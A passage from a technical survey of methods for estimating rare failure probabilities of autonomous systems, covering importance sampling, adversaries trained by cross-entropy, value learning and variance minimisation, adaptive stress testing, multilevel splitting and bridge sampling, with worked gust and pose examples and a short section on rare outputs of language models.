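The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ ab)² is at most Σ a² times Σ b², with equality when a and b are proportional. Setting a = p₀(x)√V(x)/√q(x) and b = √q(x) gives

[Σ p₀(x)√V(x)]² ≤ Σ p₀(x)² V(x)/q(x)

because the probabilities q(x) add up to 1. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so it is the lowest value the right-hand side can reach. The two are equal when a is proportional to b, which means that q(x) is proportional to p₀(x)√V(x).

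The square root appears because the outcome of a run stays uncertain even after the evaluator has chosen the starting condition. A run that fails with a small probability V gives a result of 0 or 1 whose standard deviation is very nearly √V. The evaluator gains most by testing where results vary most, and the standard deviation grows less than proportionally with V. If the starting condition determines the outcome, V(x) is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, which gives the zero-variance distribution again.

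Leaving out the square root can cancel the entire benefit. If q(x) is proportional to p₀(x)V(x), the average of the square comes to p multiplied by the nominal probability of all the starting conditions from which failure is possible. When failure is possible from every start, this is exactly the value for plain Monte Carlo. More generally, if the evaluator raises V(x) to the power α, the average of the square is

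Σ p₀(x) V(x)^α × Σ p₀(x) V(x)^(1−α)

Replacing α by 1 − α only swaps the two sums, so an exponent of 1 is no better than an exponent of 0, which removes the dependence on V(x). The minimum is at an exponent of one half.

For example, suppose that one starting pose in 1,000 is awkward and leads to a fall in one run out of 10, while the others lead to a fall in one run out of 100,000. The awkward poses then account for 91 percent of the failure probability.

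| Poses drawn in proportion to | Share of awkward poses | Rollouts that fail | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0.1% | 0.011% | 909,000 |
| p₀ × √V | 9.1% | 0.91% | 99,700 |
| p₀ × V | 90.9% | 9.1% | 909,000 |

The last proposal produces ten times as many failures as the one with the square root, but nearly all of them come from awkward poses. A fall from an ordinary pose counts as 11 whole failures. A test of 10,000 rollouts will usually contain no such fall, and its estimate will be about 9 percent too low. In about one test in 110, a single such fall will make the estimate roughly ten times too high.

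Uesato and colleagues choose starting conditions by rejection sampling. They draw a condition from the nominal distribution, keep it with probability √V(x), and otherwise discard it and draw another. They use a trained network's prediction in place of the true V(x), so discarding a condition takes one pass through the network and no rollout. They weight each failure by the average of √V over many nominal conditions, divided by √V(x) for the condition that led to the failure. Errors in the prediction only reduce the estimate's precision, provided that the prediction never comes too close to zero. They also leave the exponent on V adjustable, suggesting that a value above one half may work better if the network overestimates failure probabilities, and a value below one half if it underestimates them.

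A perfect prediction would still leave a large error, because the adversary has no control after the start. In the pose example, no choice of starting poses can do better than 99,700 rollouts. Xu and colleagues object that methods of this kind ignore everything that happens during the run. The objection is fair when a simulator gives access to the disturbances at every step, but in many physical tests an evaluator can choose only the start.

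Many tests fall between these two cases because the adversary controls some disturbances at each step and leaves the rest to chance. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument also covers these tests if we apply it backwards from the last step. Let M(s) be the lowest average square that an adversary can achieve from state s onwards. The best probability for a disturbance x is proportional to its nominal probability times the square root of the average of M over the states that x might lead to. If nothing is left to chance, M equals V² and the square root is V, which gives the ideal rule for single steps. If the adversary controls only the start, the average square after it is V, so the best probability is proportional to the nominal probability times the square root of V.

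### Randomness in the policy's own outputs

The policy itself can be random, since many learned policies assign a probability to each possible action and then draw one. Uesato and colleagues removed this randomness from their driving policy by always taking the most probable action, which also cut its failure probability by about half. If the evaluator has to test the policy unchanged, it can treat the policy's draws as disturbances. Their nominal probabilities are known exactly because the network outputs them, but the evaluator then needs access to those outputs as well as to the simulator.

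Language models work this way, drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model will produce a specified rare output. The ideal rule would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the output still follows, but computing that chance exactly could mean summing over some 10⁴⁷ possible texts even for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small. They instead use a copy of the model as the adversary, training it to produce the output more often while penalising departures from the original. The original model stays unchanged, and the importance weight of a text is the product, over its tokens, of the original's probability divided by the copy's. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens,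 chosen because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For single tokens with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, plain Monte Carlo needed roughly 950 to 1,750 times as much computing time as their method, including training, to come within a factor of ten of the truth in 95 percent of estimates. When the event required three tokens, the gain was at most 35-fold, and for the more common combinations training took so long that plain Monte Carlo needed less computing time overall. These events are much simpler than a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for complex failures remain hard to check because there are no reliable true probabilities to compare them with.

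## How is the adversary trained?

The ideal rule requires the failure probability of every state a run might reach, and the evaluator knows none of these probabilities at the start of a test. Training therefore approximates the rule from rollouts. The adversary produces a batch of rollouts, the simulation shows which ones fail, and an update changes the adversary's probabilities before the next batch. Researchers have used four different targets for this update.

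| Aim of training | Algorithm by | What the update uses | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution of failures | Corso and colleagues | Failing rollouts and their weights | An adversary and a weighted estimate |
| Learn each state's failure probability | Xu and colleagues | Single steps | Failure probabilities by state, and an adversary |
| Minimise the variance of the estimate | Feng and colleagues | Crashes from a separate, fixed sampling rule | An adversary for a later test |
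| Find the likeliest failure, then sample around it | Lipkis and Agogino | A reward for likely failures | One disturbance per state, to which the evaluator adds noise |

### Matching the distribution of failures

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the zero-variance distribution q* and an adversary q, it is

D(q*‖q) = Σ q*(x) log[q*(x)/q(x)]

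The divergence D(q*‖q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the adversary cannot produce some failure x, then q(x) is zero and the divergence is infinite, so minimizing the divergence also enforces the support condition. The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose a pendulum falls left and right equally often, and an adversary reproduces the left falls perfectly but never produces a right one. Then D(q*‖q) is infinite, while the reversed divergence D(q‖q*) is log 2, or about 0.69. Training on the reversed form can therefore settle on a single failure mode.

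Minimising D(q*‖q) does not require knowing p. The logarithm splits into log q*(x) − log q(x), and the adversary affects only the second term. Substituting q*(x) = f(x)p₀(x)/p turns the task into maximising Σ f(x)p₀(x) log q(x), since the constant 1/p does not change where the maximum lies. The evaluator can estimate this sum from rollouts that the current adversary has already produced:

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ)

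The update thus gives each failure its importance weight and picks the adversary under which the weighted failures are most probable.

If the adversary uses one gust probability for all ten steps, the best value is the weighted share of gusty steps among the failures. For the typical test of 253 rollouts described earlier, this share is 0.606, which is also how often the ideal adversary produces a gust. Leaving out the weights would give 0.70, because an adversary with a gust probability of 0.6 already produces too many failures with seven or more gusts. If the evaluator repeated the unweighted update, the gust probability would keep rising towards 1. The adversary would end up producing ten gusts in every rollout, and the estimate would be 10⁻¹⁰.

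The cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues credit to Rubinstein and Kroese, repeats the weighted update in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of rollouts from the current adversary and compute their weights.
2. Sort them by how close they came to failure.
3. Count at least a fixed fraction of them as failures, lowering the bar for failure if there are too few real ones.
4. Refit the adversary to the weighted failures.

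In its usual form the method adjusts a few numbers, such as the mean and spread of each disturbance, and the adversary does not react to what happens during the run. Corso and colleagues replaced these numbers with a neural network that takes the state and returns a probability for each disturbance. The probability of a rollout is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the terms for the simulator's dynamics drop out because the network does not affect them. To improve the fit, they move the network's parameters in the direction

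(1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log q(xᵢₜ|sᵢₜ)

where ∇ log q is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the disturbance at step t. This has the same form as the policy gradient in reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in a rollout more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. Here f(x)w(x) replaces the reward. A failure that is fairly common under normal conditions but that the adversary seldom produces has a large weight, so it changes the network most.

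Some of the usual methods for reducing the variance of a policy gradient do not work here. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action only with rewards that come after it, but the importance weight depends on every step of the rollout, including earlier ones. Subtracting a baseline, here the failure probability expected from the current state, made the results worse, perhaps because the network had to represent numbers smaller than the failure rate.

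The complete algorithm starts by training the network to imitate the nominal distribution, so that the first weights are close to 1. It then updates the network after every 200 rollouts and stores each rollout's weight and outcome. The final estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes of all stored rollouts, including those used for training.

For continuous disturbances such as torques, the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. A Gaussian has only one peak, but the pendulum can fall either way from near upright, so Corso and colleagues train two or four networks at once and draw a set number of rollouts from each. They weight each rollout by its nominal probability divided by its average probability across all the networks. They then assign each rollout to the network most likely to have produced it, and train each network only on the rollouts assigned to it. With two networks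 on the pendulum, one specialised in left falls and the other in right falls.

They report that their algorithms still fail when there are many disturbances to choose at each step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* attributes this to the variance of the gradient, since a few rollouts with huge weights can dominate an update. Its algorithm, SPAIS, keeps the same divergence but trains the adversary on a set of rollouts that approximates a sample from the failure distribution. In each round, the adversary generates a new rollout for every one in the set, and the new one replaces the old with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are their weights. (A gradual boundary between safe and failed rollouts keeps these weights above zero.) The adversary then fits the whole set with equal weights, so a rollout with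 a large weight tends to stay in the set for many rounds instead of dominating one update. At the end, SPAIS uses importance weights to estimate p from all the rollouts it has generated.

### Newer models of the failure distribution

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 still aims to match the failure distribution but gives the adversary a more flexible form. Many of these algorithms come from structural reliability, where engineers choose all the random inputs at once rather than step by step. To handle a rollout, the algorithms would have to treat its whole sequence of disturbances as one long input.

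Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, apply the cross-entropy update to several proposals at once while moving the failure threshold towards its true value. They weight samples by the average of the proposals, as Corso and colleagues do, and reuse all past samples in the final estimate. They criticise an earlier method for moving a single proposal to the best sample found so far, which can lead the proposal to one failure mode and away from the others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) builds the proposal from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values stay fairly probable. This guards against the very large weights that arise when a proposal's tails are too thin. One of its test problems has three failure regions, the third of which is easy to miss during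 the updates.

Other algorithms use normalizing flows. A flow draws a point from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and turns it into a disturbance with a learned, invertible function. Inverting the function recovers the point that produced a given disturbance. The point's density and the amount the function stretches space there give the disturbance's exact probability density. Flows can therefore represent complicated distributions with many peaks and still supply the densities needed for importance weights.

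*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) first fits a mixture of Gaussians under constraints that keep it stable, then trains a flow that starts from that mixture. The training can use either order of the divergence. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows into one proposal. One predecessor it lists, NOFIS, trains a sequence of flows on progressively rarer events. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) keep the flow fixed and search for a proposal in its latent space, where exploring is easier. They tested this on simulated racing cars and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

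Diffusion models can also be trained to sample from the failure distribution, but they are less suited to computing its total probability. Such a model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps until a complete sequence of disturbances remains. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced DiFS, an algorithm of this kind, and tested it on sequences of up to 1,200 numbers. Giving the model a target for how close the run should come to failure halved the number of training rounds on a simple problem. A diffusion model does not readily give the probability of what it generates, so the evaluator has no q(x) to divide by.

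Researchers have mostly used these models to study failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generated sensor errors that lead to collisions, including in a scenario where the cross-entropy method produced no failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) tried to train one model for an intersection where another car could approach from any of four directions. Cars from the north caused far more failures than the rest, so those failures soon dominated the training data and the model missed failures from the other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved this, but only because the researchers already knew which cases to separate.

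### Learning the failure probability of each state

The ideal rule multiplies each disturbance's nominal probability by V(s′)/V(s), where V is the failure probability from a state. Accelerated Policy Evaluation, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, estimates V directly and recalculates the adversary from it. In its basic form it keeps a table with an estimate v(s) for every state. After each step from s to s′ under disturbance x, it updates the entry for s:

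v(s) ← (1 − α) v(s) + α [p₀(x|s)/q(x|s)] [r + v(s′)]

Here r is 1 if the step ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, v is zero in every state where a run ends, and α is a step size that shrinks over time. This is a temporal-difference update, which moves the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next without waiting for the run to finish. The ratio p₀/q corrects for the adversary having chosen the disturbance. Next, the algorithm updates the adversary's probability for that disturbance:

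q(x|s) ← max(δ, p₀(x|s) [r + v(s′)]/v(s))

It then rescales the probabilities in that state to sum to 1. Apart from the small constant δ, this is the ideal rule with estimates in place of the true values. The constant is a floor that keeps the ratio p₀/q bounded. Without it, a disturbance leading to a state from which no run had yet failed would get probability zero, and the adversary would never try it again.

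The two updates help each other because a more accurate table improves the adversary, which in turn makes the table more accurate by reducing the noise in its updates. In the gust example, the failure probability after four gusts in five steps is 0.081. A gust in step six raises it to 0.344, and a calm step lowers it to 0.052. If the adversary produces a gust with probability 0.2, the corrected value used in the update is 0.172 after a gust and 0.059 after a calm step. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to the correct 0.081, but each one is far off. If the adversary uses the ideal gust probability of 0.42, both values are 0.081 and the noise disappears.

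Xu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for finite tables with discrete states and disturbances. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the algorithm keeps learning, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, the estimates converge to the true failure probabilities and the adversary converges to the zero-variance one. Strictly, the adversary cannot converge fully where the ideal probability is below the floor, and there it gets only as close as δ allows. The single-step update is exact only if the policy under test is deterministic.

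The proof follows one by Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006) for Markov chains, which move at random between a finite number of states with no decisions involved. Xu and colleagues added the policy under test and separated its actions from the environment's disturbances. Their adversary needs to choose only the disturbance, not the entire next state.

A table cannot hold every position and speed of two cars, so for such cases Xu and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of a state from the values of similar ones. They preferred it to a neural network because it needs less data and because a network could fail to learn from the few failures among thousands of safe steps. They also replace the adversary's list of probabilities with a normalizing flow. After a run that fails, the algorithm adjusts the flow slightly to make the disturbances in that run more likely,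 using the reversed divergence at each step. It also spreads the credit for the failure back over the whole run and averages each new version of the flow with the old one to keep training stable.

No theorem covers this version. The proof for a table shows that repeated updates shrink the error on average when each update changes only one entry. That argument doesn't apply to a Gaussian process, because an update at one state also shifts the predictions for its neighbours. Xu and colleagues also stop training once the failure rate looks satisfactory, although a high failure rate does not guarantee a good proposal.

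Another weakness is that the algorithm reports its learned value for the starting state as the failure probability, so an error in the Gaussian process becomes an error in the reported probability. The proof that importance sampling is unbiased does not apply, because the reported probability is not a weighted average of complete rollouts. An evaluator could avoid this by freezing the trained adversary, running new rollouts with it, and taking the weighted average of their outcomes.

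Corso and colleagues have a value-based variant that already separates the two roles. A neural network learns Q(s, x), the probability of failure after disturbance x in state s, and the adversary's distribution is p₀(x|s)Q(s, x)/V(s). The algorithm computes this directly when there are only a few possible torques, and trains a Gaussian to match it when torques are continuous. To update Q, it averages over every disturbance that could come next, whereas Xu and colleagues use only the one that occurred. The estimate of p still comes from weighted rollouts, so under the support condition, errors in Q reduce only the estimate's precision.

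The variant was still less accurate than the policy-gradient algorithm. Corso and colleagues suspect that the networks failed to specialise because of the replay buffer, a store of up to 64,000 past steps from which they learn repeatedly. Training on the buffer would have fitted each network to both kinds of fall.

A more recent related paper, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), tests robot policies, including one for the four-legged Go2 that fails about once in 2,800 rollouts. It mixes a small share ε into its proposal to keep every scenario possible, much as Xu and colleagues use δ.

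### Minimising the variance directly

Neither matching the failure distribution nor learning V minimises the quantity the evaluator ultimately cares about, the number of rollouts. For a failure, q*(x)/q(x) equals w(x)/p, so D(q*‖q) is the average logarithm of w/p over failures in their natural proportions. The number of rollouts, N = (w̄/p − 1)/e², depends on the average of w/p itself. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and therefore

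N ≥ (exp(D) − 1)/e²

The divergence D gives only a lower limit on the number of rollouts needed. With a gust probability of 0.6, D is 1.15 and the limit for a 10 percent relative error is 216 rollouts, close to the 252 needed. For the adversary that produces gusts with probability 0.95 in the first six steps and 0.1 afterwards, D is 7.46 and the limit is about 173,000, but the test needs 55 million. The limit is so far below the actual number because the logarithm in D reduces the influence of the few failures with weights above 1,000, which cause most of the variance.

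Feng and colleagues use the variance of the estimate as the training objective. In their highway tests, they use a measure of danger to select one surrounding vehicle and one hazardous manoeuvre at each moment, such as cutting in front of the automated car. The network outputs only the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.001 and 0.999. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, and all other vehicles drive normally. This keeps the adversary small, but training can find only the best adversary of this restricted kind.

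During training, the rollouts come from a separate distribution b, which performs the hazardous manoeuvre with a fixed probability of 0.01. At the end of each rollout, the network receives the reward

r(x) = −f(x) [p₀(x)/q(x)] [p₀(x)/b(x)]

The reward is zero for a safe rollout and negative for a crash. To find its average, multiply by b(x) and sum over all rollouts:

Σ b(x) r(x) = −Σ f(x) p₀(x)²/q(x)
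= −Σ q(x) f(x) w(x)²

The last line is minus the estimator's second moment, which is the average square of a single result. The variance of a single result is this second moment minus p², and p does not depend on the adversary. So the adversary with the highest average reward gives the lowest variance.

In the gust example, if b produces gusts with probability 0.3, a rollout with six gusts gives a reward of −2.5 millionths to an adversary that uses a gust probability of 0.5, −2.1 millionths to one that uses 0.6, and −2.6 millionths to one that uses 0.7. The reward penalises an adversary for giving a crash too little probability, even though that adversary did not produce the rollout. Rewards this small are hard for a neural network to learn from, so Feng and colleagues rescale them and clip them to between −100 and 100. When clipping takes effect, it reduces the largest penalties, so the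 average reward no longer exactly equals minus the second moment.

The training data come from a separate distribution b because an adversary that generated its own data would never be penalised for missing a crash it never produced. If it produced no crashes at all, it would receive zero, the highest possible reward. Feng and colleagues warn that such training can teach the adversary to avoid producing crashes that are hard to evaluate. They show that the best b is proportional to q*(x)²/q(x), which means testing most where the current adversary assigns too low a probability to a likely crash. In practice they keep b fixed and report that manoeuvre probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 all work.

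The adversary is a network with three layers of 256 units, trained on 500 processor cores with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The one major change to standard training is that the adversary learns only from moments when a manoeuvre could affect the outcome. Ordinary training made no progress because crashes were so rare.

### Starting from the likeliest failure

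Adaptive stress testing, an older technique that developers have used on aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving cars, trains an adversary to find the most likely failure. At each step before a failure, the adversary gets the reward log p₀(x|s), which is higher for more likely disturbances. It also gets a bonus if it reaches a failure, or a penalty if the run ends safely. The penalty equals the closest distance to failure during the run, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so if the bonus is large enough, the adversary maximizes its total reward by producing the failing sequence with the highest nominal probability.

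The technique also works on simulators that generate their own gusts from random seeds, because a search over seeds can still find failures.

An adversary trained purely to maximise reward is a poor proposal, even if it is good at causing failures. A Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, so maximising reward does not require the adversary to keep any. In the gust example, such an adversary could repeat a single pattern of six gusts, and the estimate would be that pattern's probability, 6.56 × 10⁻⁷, which is 224 times too low. With continuous disturbances, this number would be meaningless, because any exact sequence of wind speeds has probability zero. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can mistake the probability density of one failing sequence for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Rewarding crashes alone, without the logarithms, would be no better,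 because the adversary could then favour failures that almost never occur.

Changing the reward can remove the problem in principle. Suppose the adversary must always cause a failure and also receives a bonus for being unpredictable, −log q(x|s), at every step. Its average reward is then the average of log p₀(x) − log q(x) over its own rollouts, which equals log p − D(q‖q*). This is largest when q = q*, so the best adversary is now the zero-variance distribution. But the divergence is reversed, so an adversary that covers only one of two equally likely failure modes falls only 0.69 short of the maximum.

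Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, instead leave the search as it is and add randomness afterwards. Let π*(s) be the disturbance that the trained adversary chooses in state s. For disturbances that average zero under normal conditions, they sample from

q(x|s) = ε p₀(x) + (1 − ε) p₀(x − π*(s))

The proposal draws an ordinary disturbance with probability ε, and otherwise draws one and shifts it by π*(s). If the trained adversary would push an aircraft two metres to the left, the proposal usually pushes it about two metres to the left, with the normal amount of scatter. For the runway problem, the adversary trained for 25,000 episodes with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards randomness. The estimate then came from 10 million weighted rollouts, with the adversary frozen and ε set to 0.05.

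The share of ordinary disturbances keeps the ratio p₀/q at each step below 1/ε, or 20. But the adversary chooses randomly between shifted and ordinary disturbances at every step, so over the ten steps of a landing the limit on a rollout's weight is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Making the choice once per rollout would lower that limit to 20. Corso and colleagues tried a similar safeguard, defensive importance sampling, which adds the nominal distribution to the set of proposals. It did not improve their pendulum estimates, perhaps because the nominal distribution never produced a failure.

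The shift also moves the proposal to the most likely failure without reproducing the shape of the failure distribution around it, so Lipkis and Agogino expect the estimates to get worse over long runs. From any given state, the trained adversary steers toward only the more likely of two failures. A proposal can combine several failing sequences from separate searches, but each rollout has to follow one sequence throughout. Switching at every step between a sequence that pushes left and one that pushes right would leave the aircraft near the centre line.

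In their presentation of the work, Lipkis and Agogino describe a later version that uses the trained adversary to propose rollouts for a Markov chain, as SPAIS does, and so avoids the unstable weights.

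## What can the adversary learn from when failures almost never happen?

An adversary learns from failures, and a good policy produces hardly any. Safe rollouts contribute nothing to the weighted update, a table of failure probabilities that starts at zero stays at zero until a rollout fails, and the reward based on variance is zero for every rollout without a failure. The humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 rollouts, so collecting 100 falls to train an adversary would take about 11 million rollouts. Counting those 100 falls would already measure the failure probability to within 10 percent, making the adversary unnecessary.

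The adversary can learn from events that are more common than failures of the policy under test, such as failures of a weaker policy, near misses, or crashes in a model of a similar machine. Each substitute depends on an assumption about how it relates to the real failures. If that assumption is wrong, the test can need more rollouts than plain Monte Carlo.

### Weaker versions of the same policy

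A policy fails often while it is still learning, so the training run has already produced failures that the evaluator can use. Uesato and colleagues used them to train their failure predictor, a network that takes a starting condition x and a description θ of the policy and returns the probability of failure. For the driving policy, θ is the fraction of training completed. For the humanoid, θ also includes the amount of random noise in the policy's actions, because training used several noise levels to encourage exploration. They left out the beginning of training, when the policies failed constantly, and kept the last 150,000 driving rollouts and the last 200,000 humanoid rollouts.

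They explain why this can work with a simple case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here g(x) measures how dangerous the starting condition is and h(θ) how fragile the policy is. If a weaker policy fails r times as often from every starting condition, it supplies r times as many failures in the same number of rollouts, and the network learns g about r times as fast. The network may estimate h poorly for the final policy, which has hardly ever failed, but this doesn't affect which starting conditions the evaluator draws. The evaluator draws them in proportion to p₀(x)√f(x, θ), and because h is the same for every x, it cancels when the evaluator scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

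In the earlier pose example, one starting pose in 1,000 is awkward and leads to a fall in one run out of 10, while the others lead to a fall in one run out of 100,000. Suppose these figures describe a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training, and the final policy falls a hundred times less often from every pose. The checkpoint produces 100 falls in about 909,000 rollouts, and the final policy would need about 91 million to produce as many. A predictor trained on the checkpoint overestimates the final policy's failure probabilities a hundredfold, but its estimates are still correct in proportion, with awkward poses 10,000 times as dangerous as the others. The evaluator uses the square root of this ratio, so it favours awkward poses by a factor of 100, the same factor it would get from the true probabilities.

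The assumption does not hold if the final policy fails in ways that its earlier versions did not. Suppose the checkpoint's figures still hold for ordinary poses, but further training has made awkward poses as safe as ordinary ones. It has also introduced a weakness in crouching poses, which make up one pose in 1,000 and now lead to a fall in one run out of 10. If the predictor gives a crouch the same risk as an ordinary pose, the test wastes some rollouts on awkward poses and needs about 10 percent more rollouts than plain Monte Carlo. If the predictor instead rates a crouch as 10,000 times safer than an ordinary pose, perhaps because earlier versions never fell from one, the evaluator draws crouching poses 110 times less often than they normally occur, and the test needs about 100 times as many rollouts as plain Monte Carlo.

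So it is safer for the predictor to overrate an unfamiliar pose than to dismiss it. The humanoid predictor does this by design. It finds the 32 most similar poses in the training data, gives each a similarity score that falls towards zero with distance, and computes

(b + total similarity of those that led to a fall) / (2b + total similarity of all 32)

where b is a learned constant. For a pose unlike any in the data, the similarities almost vanish and the result is close to b/2b, or one half. As a further precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the adversary and using its estimate if it finds several failures. A bad predictor then at most doubles the cost.

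A list of old failures cannot replace a predictor. Rerunning the poses that had caused falls during training usually found a new fall sooner than random testing did. But one of the five humanoid policies had learned to cope with all of those poses and still fell from others. The driving policies had trained on sharper bends than the test tracks contained, so fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused crashes could occur in the test, and none of those caused a crash again.

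### Near misses and rising thresholds

Simulators often report more than whether a run failed, and may include a measure of how close it came, such as the smallest gap between two cars or the lowest height of a robot's head. An evaluator can use such a score to count near misses as failures at first and then tighten the definition of failure in stages, as the cross-entropy method does.

For the ten-step controller, the score can be the number of gusts. A real failure takes six gusts, and a batch of 200 ordinary rollouts has only a 3 percent chance of containing one. Suppose that after each batch the evaluator sets the bar at the highest number of gusts that at least a tenth of the rollouts reached, then uses the weighted rollouts at or above the bar to set the next gust probability. The table shows the result for batches large enough that chance has a negligible effect.

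| Gust probability in the batch | Rollouts with six or more gusts | Bar | Gust probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.015% | 2 gusts | 0.232 |
| 0.232 | 1.4% | 4 gusts | 0.414 |
| 0.414 | 19% | 6 gusts | 0.606 |

After three updates, the adversary reaches 0.606, the value it would have reached in one update if it had plenty of real failures to learn from.

Multilevel splitting uses the same kind of stages to estimate p without an adversary. It writes p as the chance of reaching the lowest bar, multiplied by the chance of getting from each bar to the next. For bars at two, three, four, five and six gusts, this gives

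p = 0.264 × 0.266 × 0.182 × 0.128 × 0.090 = 1.47 × 10⁻⁴

The evaluator runs a batch of ordinary rollouts and saves the simulator's state in each when the second gust occurs. It then starts several copies from each saved state and continues them with fresh random gusts. The fraction of copies that reach a third gust estimates the next factor, and the evaluator repeats this up to the sixth gust. All gusts keep their normal probabilities, so there are no importance weights.

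Structural engineers often use a version called subset simulation. As Helal and Elvira describe it, the algorithm sets each bar so that a fixed share of samples passes it, then generates new samples above the bar with a Markov chain. The chain makes small random changes to a sample and rejects any that would take it below the bar. Subset simulation also works when a simulation has no intermediate state to copy.

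Each factor is a plain Monte Carlo estimate of a fairly common event, and for small errors the squared relative errors of independent factors add up. If each stage uses n rollouts and pₖ is the factor for stage k, the squared relative error of the product is about

(1/n) Σ (1 − pₖ)/pₖ

In the gust example the sum is 27, so a relative error of 10 percent takes 2,700 rollouts per stage, or 13,500 in total. That is one-fiftieth of what plain Monte Carlo needs, but over 50 times the 252 needed with the gust probability fixed at 0.6. If one rollout in ten passes each stage, estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes about 32,000 rollouts, and one in a billion takes about 73,000. These figures are optimistic because copies of the same rollout share a history, so they are not fully independent. Helal and Elvira warn that too few samples in any stage can make the final estimate very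 inaccurate.

Splitting suits an evaluator who can save and restart a simulation but cannot change or calculate the probabilities of its disturbances. It also avoids the widely varying weights that importance sampling can produce over long rollouts, and it doesn't require training a network, which may not be worthwhile for a single evaluation. A learned adversary is the better choice on a test track, where the evaluator cannot save a near miss partway through and restart from there. It can also be reused, whereas splitting has to start again from the lowest threshold for each new policy. Feng and colleagues used their trained adversary on a second car model without retraining it and still got an accurate crash rate.

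Bridge sampling replaces the sharp bars with a penalty that grows as a rollout falls further short of failure. The penalty becomes harsher at each stage. Let ρₖ(x) be the nominal probability of x after the penalty at stage k, and Zₖ the sum of ρₖ(x) over all x. With no penalty, Z₀ is 1, and once the penalty eliminates everything except failures, Zₖ equals p. The evaluator estimates the ratio between neighbouring stages from rollouts of both:

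Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over stage k − 1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over stage k)

The upper average is Σ√(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ) divided by Zₖ₋₁, and the lower one is the same sum divided by Zₖ, so the sum cancels in their ratio and leaves Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁. Multiplying the ratios for all stages gives p. The estimate is most precise when neighbouring stages overlap well.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed this idea for controllers in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). Their search for failures combines two gradients. The gradient of the nominal log-probability points towards more plausible disturbances, and the gradient of the score points towards failure. Together they steer the search, whereas splitting only discards attempts that went the wrong way. But the method requires the gradient of the score, which many simulators do not supply. Their tests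 included optimising the design of high-precision rockets and comparing two learned navigation systems.

All staged methods assume that the score rises on the way to every important kind of failure. Suppose the ten-step controller also fails when a sensor cuts out in calm air, and that these failures are as likely as failures from gusts. A first-stage threshold of two gusts discards every calm rollout, so the estimate is half the true value.

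Even a good score can lead the search to only one of several failure modes. In a two-dimensional example from Helal and Elvira, x₁ and x₂ follow standard normal distributions, and the system fails when x₂ + 0.7(x₁ − 0.1)² reaches 5. The most likely failures are near x₁ = −2.4 and x₁ = 2.6, and the density is about 1.6 times as high at the first point as at the second. A single proposal that always moves to the most likely sample will tend to settle near x₁ = −2.4 and sample too little near x₁ = 2.6, although both regions contribute a substantial share of the failures.

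Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with subset simulation or the cross-entropy method, arguing that neither would work well with a binary failure signal. If every safe rollout scores 0 and every failure scores 1, all rollouts in a batch without failures get the same score, so no intermediate threshold can separate them. They estimate that fitting a good proposal to the final humanoid with the cross-entropy method would take significantly more than 300,000 rollouts.

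The objection is right about binary signals, but the humanoid experiment did not have to use one. A fall is when the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres, so the lowest head height in each run could have served as a score. It is less clear whether this score would have helped, because a low point of one metre might come from a near fall or a harmless crouch. Some failures have no near misses. If a camera network abruptly stops recognising a lorry, the distance to the lorry may give no warning until it is too late for staging to help.

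### A stand-in for the car under test

Even when a car never crashes in testing, an evaluator can often tell which manoeuvres around it are dangerous. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used this idea to build a highway simulation in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. At each moment, the simulation uses a criticality score to select one surrounding vehicle as the adversary.

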